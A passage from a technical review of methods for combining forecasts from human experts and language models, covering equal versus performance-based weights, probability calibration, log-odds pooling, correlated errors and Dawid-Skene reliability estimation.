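The last term is the extra error from using the wrong weight. Equal weights are always |½ − w*| away from w*, while the distance for fitted weights depends on which seed questions the tester used. Fitted weights do better on average only if their mean squared distance from w* is below (½ − w*)². When the forecasters are equally good, w* is ½, so fitting can only add error.

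If two forecasters have error variances of 1 and 1.5, the ideal weight for the better one is 0.6, which lowers the combined variance only from 0.625 under equal weights to 0.60. If a tester estimates both variances from ten seed questions and puts the estimates into the formula for w*, the resulting weight typically misses 0.6 by about 0.15, assuming normally distributed errors, while equal weights miss it by 0.1. The fitted weights give a variance of 0.65 on average, which is worse than equal weights. In this example, fitted weights beat equal weights only with 23 or more seed questions.

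| Variance of the combined error | Forecasters with variances 1 and 1.5 | Forecasters with variances 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal weights | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Weights fitted on ten seeds | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Equal weights | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| Better forecaster alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If two forecasters have error variances of 1 and 4, ten seed questions are plenty for setting useful weights, and the plain average does worse than the better forecaster alone. When errors are independent, the average does worse whenever one forecaster's error variance is more than three times the other's. The case for equal weights therefore applies to panels whose members are close in quality, or whose quality the tester can measure only roughly.

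### The record with human experts

The longest test of the question comes from Cooke's classical model, which weights experts by statistical accuracy times information. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) collected 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions (questions with known answers).

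People who use the method ran these studies. According to the list in Cooke (2016), *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, eleven came from the Center for Disease Dynamics, Economics & Policy, where Colson worked. Willy Aspinall, a regular co-author of Cooke's, ran another eleven. Delft University of Technology, where Cooke developed the method, ran four. The clients were mostly public bodies, universities and foundations.

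Colson and Cooke (2018) report that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Yet when the analysts averaged each panel's distributions with equal weights, the result had a statistical accuracy of at least 0.05 in 32 of the 33 studies. Averaging helps because overconfident experts are often confident in different answers. If one expert's range runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, the averaged distribution covers both and expresses far more uncertainty than either expert did. But the combined range may be too wide to be useful.

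Performance weights beat equal weights on the combined score in 32 of the 33 studies, with a score typically 3.4 times as high. This is weak evidence, because the same seed questions were used to set the weights, determine the cutoff for excluding experts and test the result. Without the cutoff, equal weights come out ahead in six studies instead of one, based on the published scores.

Comparing performance weights with equal weights can mislead if the test uses the same seed questions (those with known answers) that set the performance weights. In a study of the effectiveness of surgical procedures, performance weights scored 0.61 on those questions and equal weights scored 0.36. But when Colson and Cooke set the weights on some of the questions and tested them on the rest, equal weights did better on average at every size of training set.

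### The dispute over held-out seeds

Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008. He removed one seed at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and tested them on the missing seed. The data came from the 45 earlier panels that Cooke and Goossens (2008) compiled in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*. In a preliminary sample of 14 studies, performance weights did better than equal weights in nine, which would happen by chance about one time in five. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng then applied the same test to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights. When they extended it to 40, they found no significant difference.

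Colson and Cooke repeat Cooke's argument that this test is biased against the weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. If weights are proportional to the probability each expert gave to the results, they get equal weights and the pool gives heads a 50% chance. If the tester removes one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pool gives the removed tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head shifts the weights the other way, so the pool predicts every removed toss badly.

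The example relies on an exact tie between heads and tails. Averaged over all possible samples, a held-out seed is as fair a test as a new question if the seeds are independent and the tester scores each question separately and then averages the scores. Cooke's argument is stronger for the statistical accuracy score, which a tester calculates from all the held-out answers together. But part of the penalty is real, because a weight that jumps from 50% to 80% when one toss is left out will also be unreliable on new questions.

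Cooke also disputes Lin and Cheng's figures. For a study of movable barriers, they reported scores of 0.06 for the weighted combination and 0.13 for equal weights, whereas Cooke and Goossens had published 0.54 and 0.13. In six of the 28 studies, Cooke could not work out which panel Lin and Cheng had used.

Other researchers divided each study's seeds into a training set, which fixed the weights, and a test set. For the 13 earlier panels with the most seeds, Cooke split the seeds in half and used each half to predict the other. Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues tried every possible split in 62 studies, making 75 million predictions. Colson and Cooke corrected some errors in Eggstaff's code and applied it to the 33 newer studies. Their main measure uses every split with 80% of the seeds in the training set, so a study with ten seeds has 45 different test sets of two. *Expert forecasting with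 and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended this analysis to 49 studies, including the same 33. Mazzuchi had also worked on Eggstaff's study, so these replies come largely from people close to the method.

| Test on held-out seeds | Studies | Seeds held out | Performance weights ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen, 2008 | 14 | One at a time | 9 studies |
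| Lin and Cheng, 2009 | 40 | One at a time | No significant difference |
| Cooke, 2008 | 13 | Half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, 2014 | 62 | Every possible split | 45 studies |
| Colson and Cooke, 2017 | 33 | 20% | 26 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues, 2020 | 49 | 20% | 42 studies |

If the two methods were equally good, 26 or more wins in 33 studies would occur about once in a thousand tries. Performance weights therefore still do better on new questions, but by much less, as the typical ratio of the two combined scores fell from 3.4 to 1.4. When only 20% to 40% of the seeds went into the training set, performance weights won more often than not, but by margins that chance could explain.

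Tests with independent code haven't settled the matter. Franco Flandoli and colleagues, including Aspinall, tested five datasets and found that performance weights were generally more accurate. Cooke reports that their code chose the cutoff incorrectly. Correcting the error didn't always favour performance weights. For a study of Vesuvius, Flandoli's group found the two methods nearly level, but with Eggstaff's code equal weights were clearly ahead, at 0.38 to 0.23.

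### What the weights gain, and what they lose

Performance weights score better on these tests because they produce narrower ranges, but equal weights are better calibrated. On the held-out seeds of the 49 studies, statistical accuracy averaged 0.54 for equal weights and 0.43 for performance weights. Cooke and colleagues consider that loss modest and think the gain in information more than makes up for it.

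The loss may matter more than they suggest, because a test set of two questions can't measure calibration well. On two questions, perfectly calibrated 90% ranges would have an average statistical accuracy of about 0.56, and 90% ranges that contained the truth only 70% of the time would still average about 0.40. If the overconfident ranges had twice the information score, their combined score would be about 40% higher. With ten test questions, their lead would shrink to less than 10%. A user who needs ranges that contain the truth 90% of the time has reason to prefer equal weights even where performance weights have the higher combined score.

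The weights can also be very unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seeds. Cooke and colleagues calculated weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 seeds, and eight experts received some weight in at least one set. For seven of these eight, the weight ranged from zero to one, so an expert could dominate the panel or have no influence depending on which three seeds were left out. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that such a test supports the weighting method in general but not the particular weights a study uses.

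Performance weights helped most when a panel had at least one good expert. In Colson and Cooke's data, the held-out score with performance weights was typically 1.5 times the score with equal weights if the best expert had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, and 1.1 times otherwise. The number of experts or seed questions made no clear difference, although few of these studies had more than 16 seed questions.

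*Is every expert equal?* (Harkema, 2022), a Delft bachelor's thesis that Cooke helped to supervise, examined where the differences between experts come from by applying Cooke's shuffling test to the best expert in each of 50 panels. Across all the studies, chance again could not explain the differences in scores. Harkema could not rule out chance for health studies alone or policy studies alone, but real differences are also harder to detect in these smaller groups. The thesis suggests that performance weights may work mainly by reducing the influence of poor experts, which a user could also do by excluding them and averaging the rest.

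### A test in ecology

Researchers at the University of Melbourne who normally use equal weights tried Cooke's method on their own data. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, had 58 experts in eight groups answer 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey of a reef would find. Later monitoring supplied the answers. (Hanea has also written about the classical model with Nane, so the group was not entirely new to it.)

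The median combined score across the eight groups was 0.41 for equal weights and 0.50 and 0.60 for two versions of performance weights with an optimized cutoff. Median statistical accuracy was 0.36 in all three cases, so the gain again came from narrower ranges. The groups' best estimates didn't reliably improve, and in some groups the weighted estimate was less accurate than the median expert's. Hemming and colleagues used the same 13 questions to set the weights and to test them, so Clemen's objection applies to their result, as they point out. They conclude that performance weights can help but that nobody can count on it in advance.

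The method of averaging mattered more than whether it used weights. When Hemming and colleagues averaged the experts' quantiles instead of their full distributions, still with equal weights, the median score was only 0.14. If one expert gives a range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, averaging their quantiles produces a range of 5 to 6, which neither expert considered likely.

Cooke and colleagues found a similar pattern for single-number predictions. The plain average of the experts' medians had errors typically 1.46 times as large as those of the median of the equally weighted distribution, and 1.65 times as large as those of the median of the performance-weighted one. Performance weights therefore improved on equal weights by about 13%, measured on the same seeds used to set the weights.

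### What carries over to AI models

The algebra for two forecasters also applies to a linear pool of two models' probabilities. The pool's Brier score equals the best score any weight could achieve plus (w − w*)² times the average squared difference between the two models' probabilities. A given error in the weight therefore worsens the score more when the models disagree more.

Suppose two frontier models' probabilities typically differ by 0.1 and the ideal weight for the better model is 0.7. Equal weights then raise the Brier score by 0.2² × 0.1², or 0.0004, which few users would notice. If a strong and a weak model's probabilities typically differ by 0.4 and the ideal weight for the strong one is 0.95, equal weights raise the score by 0.032, which is a large loss given that always answering 50% scores 0.25.

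Zheng and Zhang's MMLU results fit this pattern, since weighting by seed score barely beat equal averaging with three strong models but clearly beat it with the mixed panel of seven. Equal weights lowered accuracy in the experiment with 45 pairs of models on SuperGPQA, so averaging without any check is risky.

The case for equal weights is weaker for models than for human experts because a model can answer hundreds of seed questions, whereas Colson and Cooke's experts answered at most 17. With plenty of good seeds, a tester can make the estimation error small. Whether unequal weights are worthwhile then depends on how much the models differ.

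Simple combinations of different models have done well without seed questions. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate, from photographs, people's weights, the weights of small objects and the prices of products. Each task had 100 items. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2 11B, in the versions available in June 2025. The median of the three answers beat 68% of individual answers on average.

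Some of that success is guaranteed when the median is ranked against the three answers it came from, because the middle of three numbers can never be the furthest from the truth. The median also had a lower average relative error across the tasks than any single model, which is better evidence in its favor. Individual models sometimes did better on one task, but none was best on all of them, so a user without seed questions could not have known which to pick. The models' biases partly cancelled out. In one example, Qwen and GPT-4o-mini guessed a person's weight too low and Llama guessed it too high.

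The median also beat the mean in every comparison that Talebirad and colleagues could test, because one wild guess can pull a mean far from the truth. A user who chooses equal weights still has to choose how to average, and the median is often safer for numerical estimates. The risk is smaller for probabilities, which can't fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

In an initial analysis, Talebirad and colleagues found no significant benefit from weighting the answers by the models' token probabilities. This is evidence against weighting models by their own confidence, but not against using seed questions to set the weights, which they did not test. They do propose a similar extension, giving more weight to models with less bias on a particular kind of task. The models were also small or old by late 2026, and their combined estimates were still poor. For product prices, the average relative error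 was 88% from the photo alone and 45% when the models also saw the product's title.

Talebirad and colleagues also describe a 2024 forecasting study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, in which twelve language models gave probabilities for 31 yes/no questions. The models' combined forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from those of a crowd of 925 people. Showing the models the crowd's median forecast improved their accuracy, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better. With only 31 questions, a test like this could miss fairly large differences.

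A user can also combine the two approaches by using seed questions only to exclude models, then averaging the rest equally. In Zheng and Zhang's experiment, averaging only the three strong models equally achieved about four-fifths of the accuracy gain from weighting all seven on MMLU, but only a little over half of it on MMLU-Pro. Zheng and Zhang chose the strong models themselves, and a user relying on seed scores might sometimes choose wrongly. Still, spotting a model that is much worse than the others takes fewer seeds than ranking several good ones.

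## The case for correcting the probabilities and learning the combination

A trust weight changes how much a model counts but doesn't correct its errors. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 whenever its real chance of being right is 0.75. A user who halves its weight still includes 0.9 in the average, and gives up half of the model's useful information. In the extreme case, if a model got every yes/no question wrong, weights based on seed scores would nearly remove it from the panel, yet a user who reversed its answers would always be right.

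Weights that sum to 1 also keep the combined probability between the models' lowest and highest probabilities. If every model states 0.9 and is right 75% of the time, any set of weights gives 0.9. A third group of researchers therefore uses the seed questions to correct the probabilities and to fit all the weights together so that the combined forecast scores as well as possible.

### Correcting one model

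The common corrections work on log-odds. Temperature scaling divides a model's log-odds by a number T, which the tester fits on the seeds. A T above 1 pulls probabilities toward 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them away from it. Platt scaling fits a slope a and an intercept b:

corrected log-odds = a × (stated log-odds) + b.

When b = 0, this is temperature scaling with T = 1/a. The intercept b lets the tester correct a model that leans toward "yes" or "no", which temperature alone can't do. On a multiple-choice question, temperature scaling raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1.

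Suppose model A from the interest-rate example answers 100 more seeds. It states 0.9 on 60 of them and gets 45 right (75%), and it states 0.6 on the other 40 and gets 22 right (55%). In log-odds, the stated values are 2.20 and 0.41, and the observed frequencies are 1.10 and 0.20. The slope is (1.10 − 0.20)/(2.20 − 0.41) = 0.50, and the intercept is almost exactly zero. T is therefore 2, so the correction takes the square root of the odds. A stated 0.9 has odds of 9, the square root is 3, and odds of 3 are a probability of 0.75. The same rule applies to values the model never stated on the seeds, so a stated 0.97 becomes 0.85.

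The correction doesn't change any of model A's answers, so it still gets 67 of the 100 seeds right, but its average log score rises from −0.67 to −0.61. The ensemble's answer can change, though, if its average probability crosses 0.5. On the interest-rate question, correcting model A's probability from 0.90 to 0.75 lowers the equally weighted average from 0.53 to 0.48.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated probability should never get a lower corrected one. If a model is right 70% of the time when it states 0.7 but 62% of the time when it states 0.8, with equal numbers of seeds at each level, the method merges the two levels and gives both 66%. The corrected probability therefore rises in steps. This can fit odd patterns that a slope and an intercept would miss, but each step is estimated only from the seeds near it, so luck affects it more.

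None of these methods adds information. Model B's probability was 0.6 on every seed, so correcting it cannot separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater. In this system, several agents built on language models search the news separately, and each gives a probability. The comparison used the average of ten such forecasts per question, on questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of real-world events. The table gives Brier scores.

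| Correction | Set in advance | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |
| None | 0.1140 | – | – |

Alur and colleagues set the slope in advance at √3, or about 1.73, a value that Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden had proposed in 2022. It turns 0.6 into 0.67 and 0.8 into 0.92, so this correction made the forecasts more extreme, whereas model A's made them less extreme. Alur and colleagues report that language models give forecasts too close to 0.5, for instance 0.6 for an event whose true chance is 0.85. Michael and colleagues found mostly overconfidence, but on questions with settled answers. A user therefore can't assume which direction the correction should go, and a correction in the wrong direction would make the forecasts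 worse.

Sharpening helps only when a forecast is already on the right side of 0.5, since it pushes forecasts on the wrong side further from the truth. Most of the gain came from forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4 or 0.6 and 0.8. Sharpening barely moves forecasts near 0.5, and those near 0 or 1 have little room to improve.

### Showing a model its own record

A tester can also put the seed results into the prompt and leave the adjustment to the model. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had each model answer 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and state its confidence in each answer. They rewarded or penalized every answer using a rule based on the log score. Before each new question, they placed a round-by-round record with the right answers, the scores and a running verdict such as "overconfident", followed by an instruction to think step by step.

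They tried this with four models on three sets of questions: academic multiple choice, trivia and school mathematics.

| | Average accuracy | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 63.5% | 0.311 |
| Record only | 62.6% | 0.279 |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 77.8% | 0.166 |
| Record and reasoning | 77.4% | 0.130 |

Reasoning alone accounts for most of the headline drop in ECE, from 0.311 to 0.130. Llama 3.1 8B had been very confident on the mathematics questions but answered 13% of them correctly. With both changes it answered 82% correctly, which justified much of its earlier confidence. The record itself lowered the ECE by only 0.03 to 0.04.

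Fang and colleagues describe the method as needing no labeled calibration data, but the game uses 50 seed questions with known answers. Their comparison omits the obvious alternative, Platt scaling fitted on the same 50 answers.

The second scoring rule they tested isn't proper, although they call it that, because a player who is more than 50% sure gets the best expected score by stating the highest confidence allowed. The records it produced still worked almost as well, with an average ECE only 0.011 worse. They don't draw this conclusion, but if the result holds up, the models use the record as information about their past errors, and the reward hardly matters. Longer records didn't reliably help. Ten rounds often did as well as 50, and 100 rounds made Llama's calibration worse on the academic questions.

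### Why an average of calibrated models is underconfident

Even if a tester corrects every model's probabilities perfectly, their average will still be miscalibrated. Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting analyzed this problem in 2010, and Peng and colleagues cite their result as a reason to recalibrate the average even when the individual models need no correction.

Suppose an event has a prior chance of 50%, and two models have independent evidence that each points the right way 80% of the time. Each model states 0.8 or 0.2 and is perfectly calibrated. When both state 0.8, the average is also 0.8, but the event happens with probability 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94 because two independent pieces of evidence support it. When the models disagree, the average is 0.5, which is correct. They agree 68% of the time, so the average has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.68 × 0.14, or about 0.10,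 although each model's own ECE is zero.

The same thing happens with any calibrated models that sometimes differ. A calibrated forecast's covariance with the outcome equals its own variance, so a weighted average of such forecasts has a covariance of Σ wᵢVar(pᵢ) with the outcome. The variance of the average is smaller than this covariance by the sum, over all pairs of forecasts, of wᵢwⱼ times the mean squared difference between the two. So when the average moves by one point, the frequency of the event moves by more than one point (1.47 in the example), and the average becomes more underconfident as the models differ more.

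In Zheng and Zhang's seven-model panel, the pool weighted by seed scores had an ECE of 0.155 on MMLU and 0.173 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.073 and 0.074 for the majority vote. The pool got 94.3% of the MMLU questions right. If its whole calibration error was underconfidence, as its low rate of confident errors suggests, it gave its answers an average probability of about 0.79. Squaring the odds would raise 0.79 to 0.93. That looks like a better remedy than switching to the majority vote, which made confident errors more often.

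The tester should therefore fit a correction to the pool's output, whether or not they also correct the members. Correcting only the members can make the pool worse. Suppose the two models in the example were overconfident and stated 0.94 where 0.8 was right. When they agreed, their average would be 0.94, which is the true probability in that case. Correcting each model to 0.8 would lower the average to 0.8 and make a calibrated pool underconfident.

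### Fitting weights in log-odds

A learned log-odds pool combines the models and corrects the result in one step:

combined log-odds = b + Σ wᵢ × (log-odds of model i).

The tester chooses the weights, and the intercept b if there is one, to give the combined forecast the best score on the seeds. If the score is the log score, this is logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The weights needn't sum to 1, and their sum controls how confident the result is. For example, forecasts of 0.8 and 0.7 have log-odds of 1.39 and 0.85. Weights of 0.5 each give a combined probability of 0.75, while weights of 0.9 each give 0.88, which is higher than either forecast.

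Alur and colleagues point out that Platt scaling and this kind of sharpening are closely related. Averaging the log-odds and then applying a slope of d is the same as using a log-odds pool with equal weights that sum to d. With two models, their slope of √3 therefore gives each model a weight of about 0.87.

The right sum of the weights depends on how much evidence the models share. For two calibrated models with separate evidence and a prior of 50%, each weight should be 1. For two copies of the same model, the weights should sum to 1, because the second copy adds no evidence. If the models are overconfident, the sum should be lower in both cases. The tester can estimate the right sum from the seeds without working out how much shared evidence and overconfidence each affect it.

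### Mistakes that models share

Fitting the weights together also addresses a problem that no score for a single model can detect. Return to two unbiased forecasters of one quantity, with error variances σ₁² and σ₂², and let their errors have correlation ρ. The combination with the smallest error gives the second forecaster a weight of

w₂ = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

With variances of 1 and 1.2 the second forecaster is slightly worse. The table shows what it deserves at different correlations.

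| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the weaker forecaster | Error variance with best weights | Error variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 0.95 | −0.34 | 0.99 | 1.07 |

Each forecaster's score is the same in all four rows, so any method that weights forecasters by their individual scores gives them the same weights every time. At a correlation of 0.9, the weaker forecaster mostly repeats the stronger one's errors and adds some of its own. Above 0.91, its best weight is negative, because subtracting part of its forecast cancels some of the shared error.

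For a single pair, wrong weights do little harm when the correlation is high, since the two forecasts are nearly the same. Clusters of similar models are a bigger problem. Suppose a panel has nine near-copies of one model and one model with independent errors, all equally accurate with an error variance of 1. Equal weights give the copies 90% of the influence and a combined variance of 0.82. Giving the independent model half of the weight would reduce the variance to 0.50. But scoring the models one at a time would lead to equal weights, because all ten would have the same seed score.

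According to Peng and colleagues, Matthew Aitchison and colleagues found in 2026 that forecasts from frontier models can be highly correlated, so somewhat weaker but less similar models can add a lot to an ensemble. Another 2026 study, by Younes Jeddi and two colleagues, found that as language models' forecasts become more accurate, they also become more correlated with the combined forecasts of human crowds. If good forecasters converge on the same evidence, a panel of the best models may contain fewer independent opinions than its size suggests.

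The weights that Peng and colleagues estimated are consistent with this. If two models were calibrated and had separate evidence, their log-odds weights would sum to about 2. For the best pair in each of the 16 groups, the sum was below 1 in seven groups and above 1.1 in only two. When Peng and colleagues required more shared questions, nine groups remained, and all nine sums were below 1. Overconfidence would also lower the sums, so they don't measure correlation by themselves. But they suggest that multiplying two models' odds, as if their evidence were separate, would usually make a user much too confident.

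### Can two weaker models beat a stronger one?

Peng and colleagues sorted 70 models with forecasts on ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions that every member had answered. In each group they set aside the strongest model and paired up the rest, which gave 1,121 pairs in all. They fitted the weights on half of the questions and tested them on the other half.

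| Rule for combining a pair | Groups where some pair matches or beats the strongest model | Pairs that do so | Pairs that beat both of their members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear pool | 11 of 16 | 28% | 96% |
| Learned log-odds pool | 8 of 16 | 7% | 91% |
| Plain average | 8 of 16 | 6% | 66% |
| Average of log-odds | 8 of 16 | 5% | 61% |

The column for groups overstates how well every rule performs, since it counts only the best of about 70 pairs in each group. The comparison between rules is more reliable. With the same pair of models, the learned linear pool had a lower Brier score than the plain average in 85% of cases. Larger panels added little, with 12 successful groups for three models and 11 for four or five.

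It's less clear that the gains came from combining the models. In eight groups, the best pair's linear weights summed to less than 0.8, so when both models gave an event a probability of 0.5, the pool gave it less than 0.4. In one group of older models, the best pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, with weights of 0.45 and 0.23. When both forecasts were 0.9, the pool gave 0.61, and when both were 0.1, it gave 0.07. That looks like a correction for models that overestimate the chance of "yes". The pair's Brier score was 0.152, compared with 0.180 for Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model in the group, and 0.173 for the best log-odds pair. The log-odds pool in this study had no intercept, so it could pull forecasts toward 0.5 but couldn't shift them toward "no", which probably explains much of its weaker record.

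To see how much correction alone could do, Peng and colleagues applied Platt scaling to each weaker model separately. The best corrected model matched or beat the strongest model in seven groups, but matched the best pair in only two. Pairing therefore seems to help beyond correction alone, though the best of 70 pairs is more likely to do well by chance than the best of a dozen single models. The researchers never corrected the strongest model, and doing so might eliminate some of the 11 wins.

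The clearest gains also came from groups of models released by early 2025. In four groups with models from late 2025 or 2026, the best log-odds pair scored within 0.002 of the strongest model, a difference well inside the margin of error.

### A larger panel and fewer questions

Douven fit two rules to the probabilities of 15 models at once, using the 160 earlier prediction-market questions, and tested them on the 94 later ones. The rules were logistic regression on the stated probabilities and a small neural network, which can also learn interactions between models. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen true claim got a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one.

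| Rule | Brier score | Accuracy | True claim ranked above false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 57.4% | 63% |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 60.6% | 66% |
| Plain average | 0.313 | 51.1% | 50% |
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 | – | 50% |

The median did worse than the plain average, at 0.343, and the averages of log-odds did worse still. Both learned rules beat all 15 models and every fixed rule, but a forecaster who gave every question 0.5 would have beaten the neural network and come close to the logistic regression. Much of the learned rules' improvement over the plain average came from being less confident on questions the models had little information about. Logistic regression did better than the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, and its lead came from avoiding a smaller number of large errors.

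The last column suggests that the learned rules used information in the 15 forecasts that the average had lost. Lower confidence can't explain the difference, because correcting the average with a single rising curve would leave the order of its forecasts, and so its 50%, unchanged. The evidence is moderate, because with 94 questions the 63% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

Douven attributes the result to disagreement between the models. Nine of the 15 regression weights were negative, so when one of those nine models gave a claim a higher probability, the combined probability fell. The size of a model's weight correlated with how independent its errors were (0.48) but hardly at all with its accuracy (−0.08). A method that only picked out good forecasters would have produced the opposite pattern. With 15 models, though, the 0.48 correlation could be due to chance.

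To find out what the neural network had learned, Douven searched for simple formulas that imitate it. The simplest useful one subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference to a probability with the logistic function. On the 94 test questions, 48 of which were also used in the search, it scored 0.243, nearly as good as the regression on all 15 models. Douven takes this as a sign that a few complementary errors account for the benefit. But the difference between two probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so the formula can only give values from 0.27 to 0.73, and it beats a constant 0.5 by just 0.007. Its score is therefore better evidence that cautious forecasts do well than that disagreement between models is useful.

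The 160 training questions were older, and some models had probably seen the answers in training, which could have distorted the weights.

### When fusion destroys calibration

Supporters of learned combinations don't defend every formula that sharpens a forecast. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026), whose author works at a legal-AI company, tested one that failed badly. The task was to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each read 200 cases, half with a violation, and gave a probability for each case and a separate score for each paragraph. A pipeline then combined the paragraph scores, mainly by treating each one as independent evidence and multiplying the odds.

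| ECE | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability for the case | 0.158 | 0.205 |
| Fused paragraph scores | 0.457 | 0.463 |
| Plain average of paragraph scores | 0.160 | 0.125 |

Saka fused one model's scores for many paragraphs, so this isn't a test of combining models. The arithmetic is the same, however, and it went wrong in one case where the court found a violation. Claude gave that case's nine paragraphs scores from 0.56 to 0.97, with an average of 0.79, but the fused probability was 0.12.

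The formula compares each score with a base rate, which Saka had set at 89.8%, the share of violations in the training cases. A paragraph with a score of 0.70 therefore counted as evidence against a violation, and several such paragraphs outweighed the rest. Half of the test cases had violations, so a base rate of 50% would have been right. But with it, the same nine scores combine to give a probability above 0.999999. The nine paragraphs describe one dispute and overlap heavily, so they don't justify anything like that certainty.

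Saka corrected the formula by weighting each paragraph's evidence by one over the square root of the number of paragraphs. With nine paragraphs the weight is a third, and the probability for this case becomes 0.69. The corrected formula is a log-odds pool with weights well below 1. But the plain average of the scores distinguished violations from other cases just as well without needing a correction.

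### What joint fitting costs

Defenders of simpler methods reply that fitting a rule jointly requires learning more from the data. Temperature scaling fits one number per model, and Platt scaling fits two. A log-odds pool for 15 models needs 15 weights and an intercept, and the weights depend on the correlations in 105 pairs of models. Douven had about ten training questions for each weight.

High correlations make the estimates especially sensitive to error. A correlation of 0.9 measured on 20 seeds has a standard error of about 0.04. In the earlier example, a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 moves the best weight on the weaker forecaster from 0.06 to −0.34. An error in one such weight does little harm because the two forecasts are so alike, but a large panel has many weights that could be wrong. Some of Douven's nine negative weights may come from this kind of noise.

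More elaborate combiners need far more data. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) trained a combiner to choose among the answers of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. It used features such as the similarity of the answers, the quality of the reasoning and each model's record on that type of question. The best version was 4.6 percentage points more accurate than the best single model and 8.1 points more accurate than a majority vote. Kallem used about 3,200 questions with known answers to train and tune it, even though it combined only three models.

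A tester with fewer seeds can limit what the rule learns. Peng and colleagues ruled out negative weights, and Douven added a mild penalty on large ones. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) went further, with a rule that has only three parameters. The task was to decide which of two texts is better, or whether they tie, by asking one model several times. The rule weighs the margin between the two sides and the share of ties, with the weights fitted on a small labeled set. With 12 votes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, it made smaller errors than a majority vote on all eight tasks. On judging factual accuracy, the average error fell from 0.65 to 0.45, on a scale where mistaking the worse text for the better one counts as 2. The votes came from a single model, but a user with several models can also keep the rule simple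 by averaging them equally and fitting one slope to the result. A later section covers how few seeds that requires.

Joint weights are also harder to justify to the people affected by them. A user can explain that model C counts for more because it did better on the seed questions, but it's harder to explain that a "yes" from a fairly accurate model lowers the ensemble's probability because of how its errors overlap with those of 14 others. Cooke rejected directly optimized weights for human experts partly because they often don't reflect how well each expert did. A human expert might reasonably object to a negative weight, and when the weights apply to language models, an auditor or a regulator might object.

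A joint fit is also harder to maintain. When the user replaces one model, the corrections for the others remain usable, but the jointly fitted weights don't, because each weight depends on which other models are on the panel. The user has to run the new model on the old seeds and fit all the weights again.

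## The case for inferring reliability from agreement, without known answers

Score-based weights and learned corrections both need seed questions, but some researchers argue that the tester can do without them. If models make mistakes independently, they will agree more often on right answers than on wrong ones. For example, two models that both miss a four-option question will pick the same wrong option only a third of the time if they err at random. A model whose answers often match those of the others is therefore probably reliable, and the tester can judge this from the target questions alone.

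In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate reliability and the correct answers together. This addresses an apparent circularity in the argument, which judges models by whether their answers are well supported, when the well-supported answers are the ones that reliable models give.

### Estimating reliability step by step

The simplest version of the method, called one-coin Dawid-Skene, describes each model by a single number π, its reliability. A model gives the right answer with probability π and otherwise picks one of the m wrong answers at random. The method also assumes that once the right answer is fixed, the models make errors independently of one another.

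The tester fits the reliabilities by expectation maximisation (EM), which starts from a guess and alternates two steps:

1. Take the current reliabilities as correct, and calculate for every question how probable each answer is.
2. Take those probabilities as correct, and set each model's reliability to the average probability of the answers it gave.

Suppose models X, Y and Z answer ten yes/no questions. All three agree on five of them. Y is outvoted on two questions, Z on two and X on one. The tester starts by giving every model a reliability of 0.70. On a unanimous question, the odds that the shared answer is right are (0.7/0.3)³ = 12.7, a probability of 0.927. On a split question, the probability that the majority answer is right is 0.70. X was in the majority on four split questions and in the minority on one, so its new reliability is (5 × 0.927 + 4 × 0.70 + 0.30)/10 = 0.77. Y and Z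 get 0.73.

| | Reliability of X | Reliability of Y and Z | Probability that X is right when Y and Z oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| After round 1 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| After round 2 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
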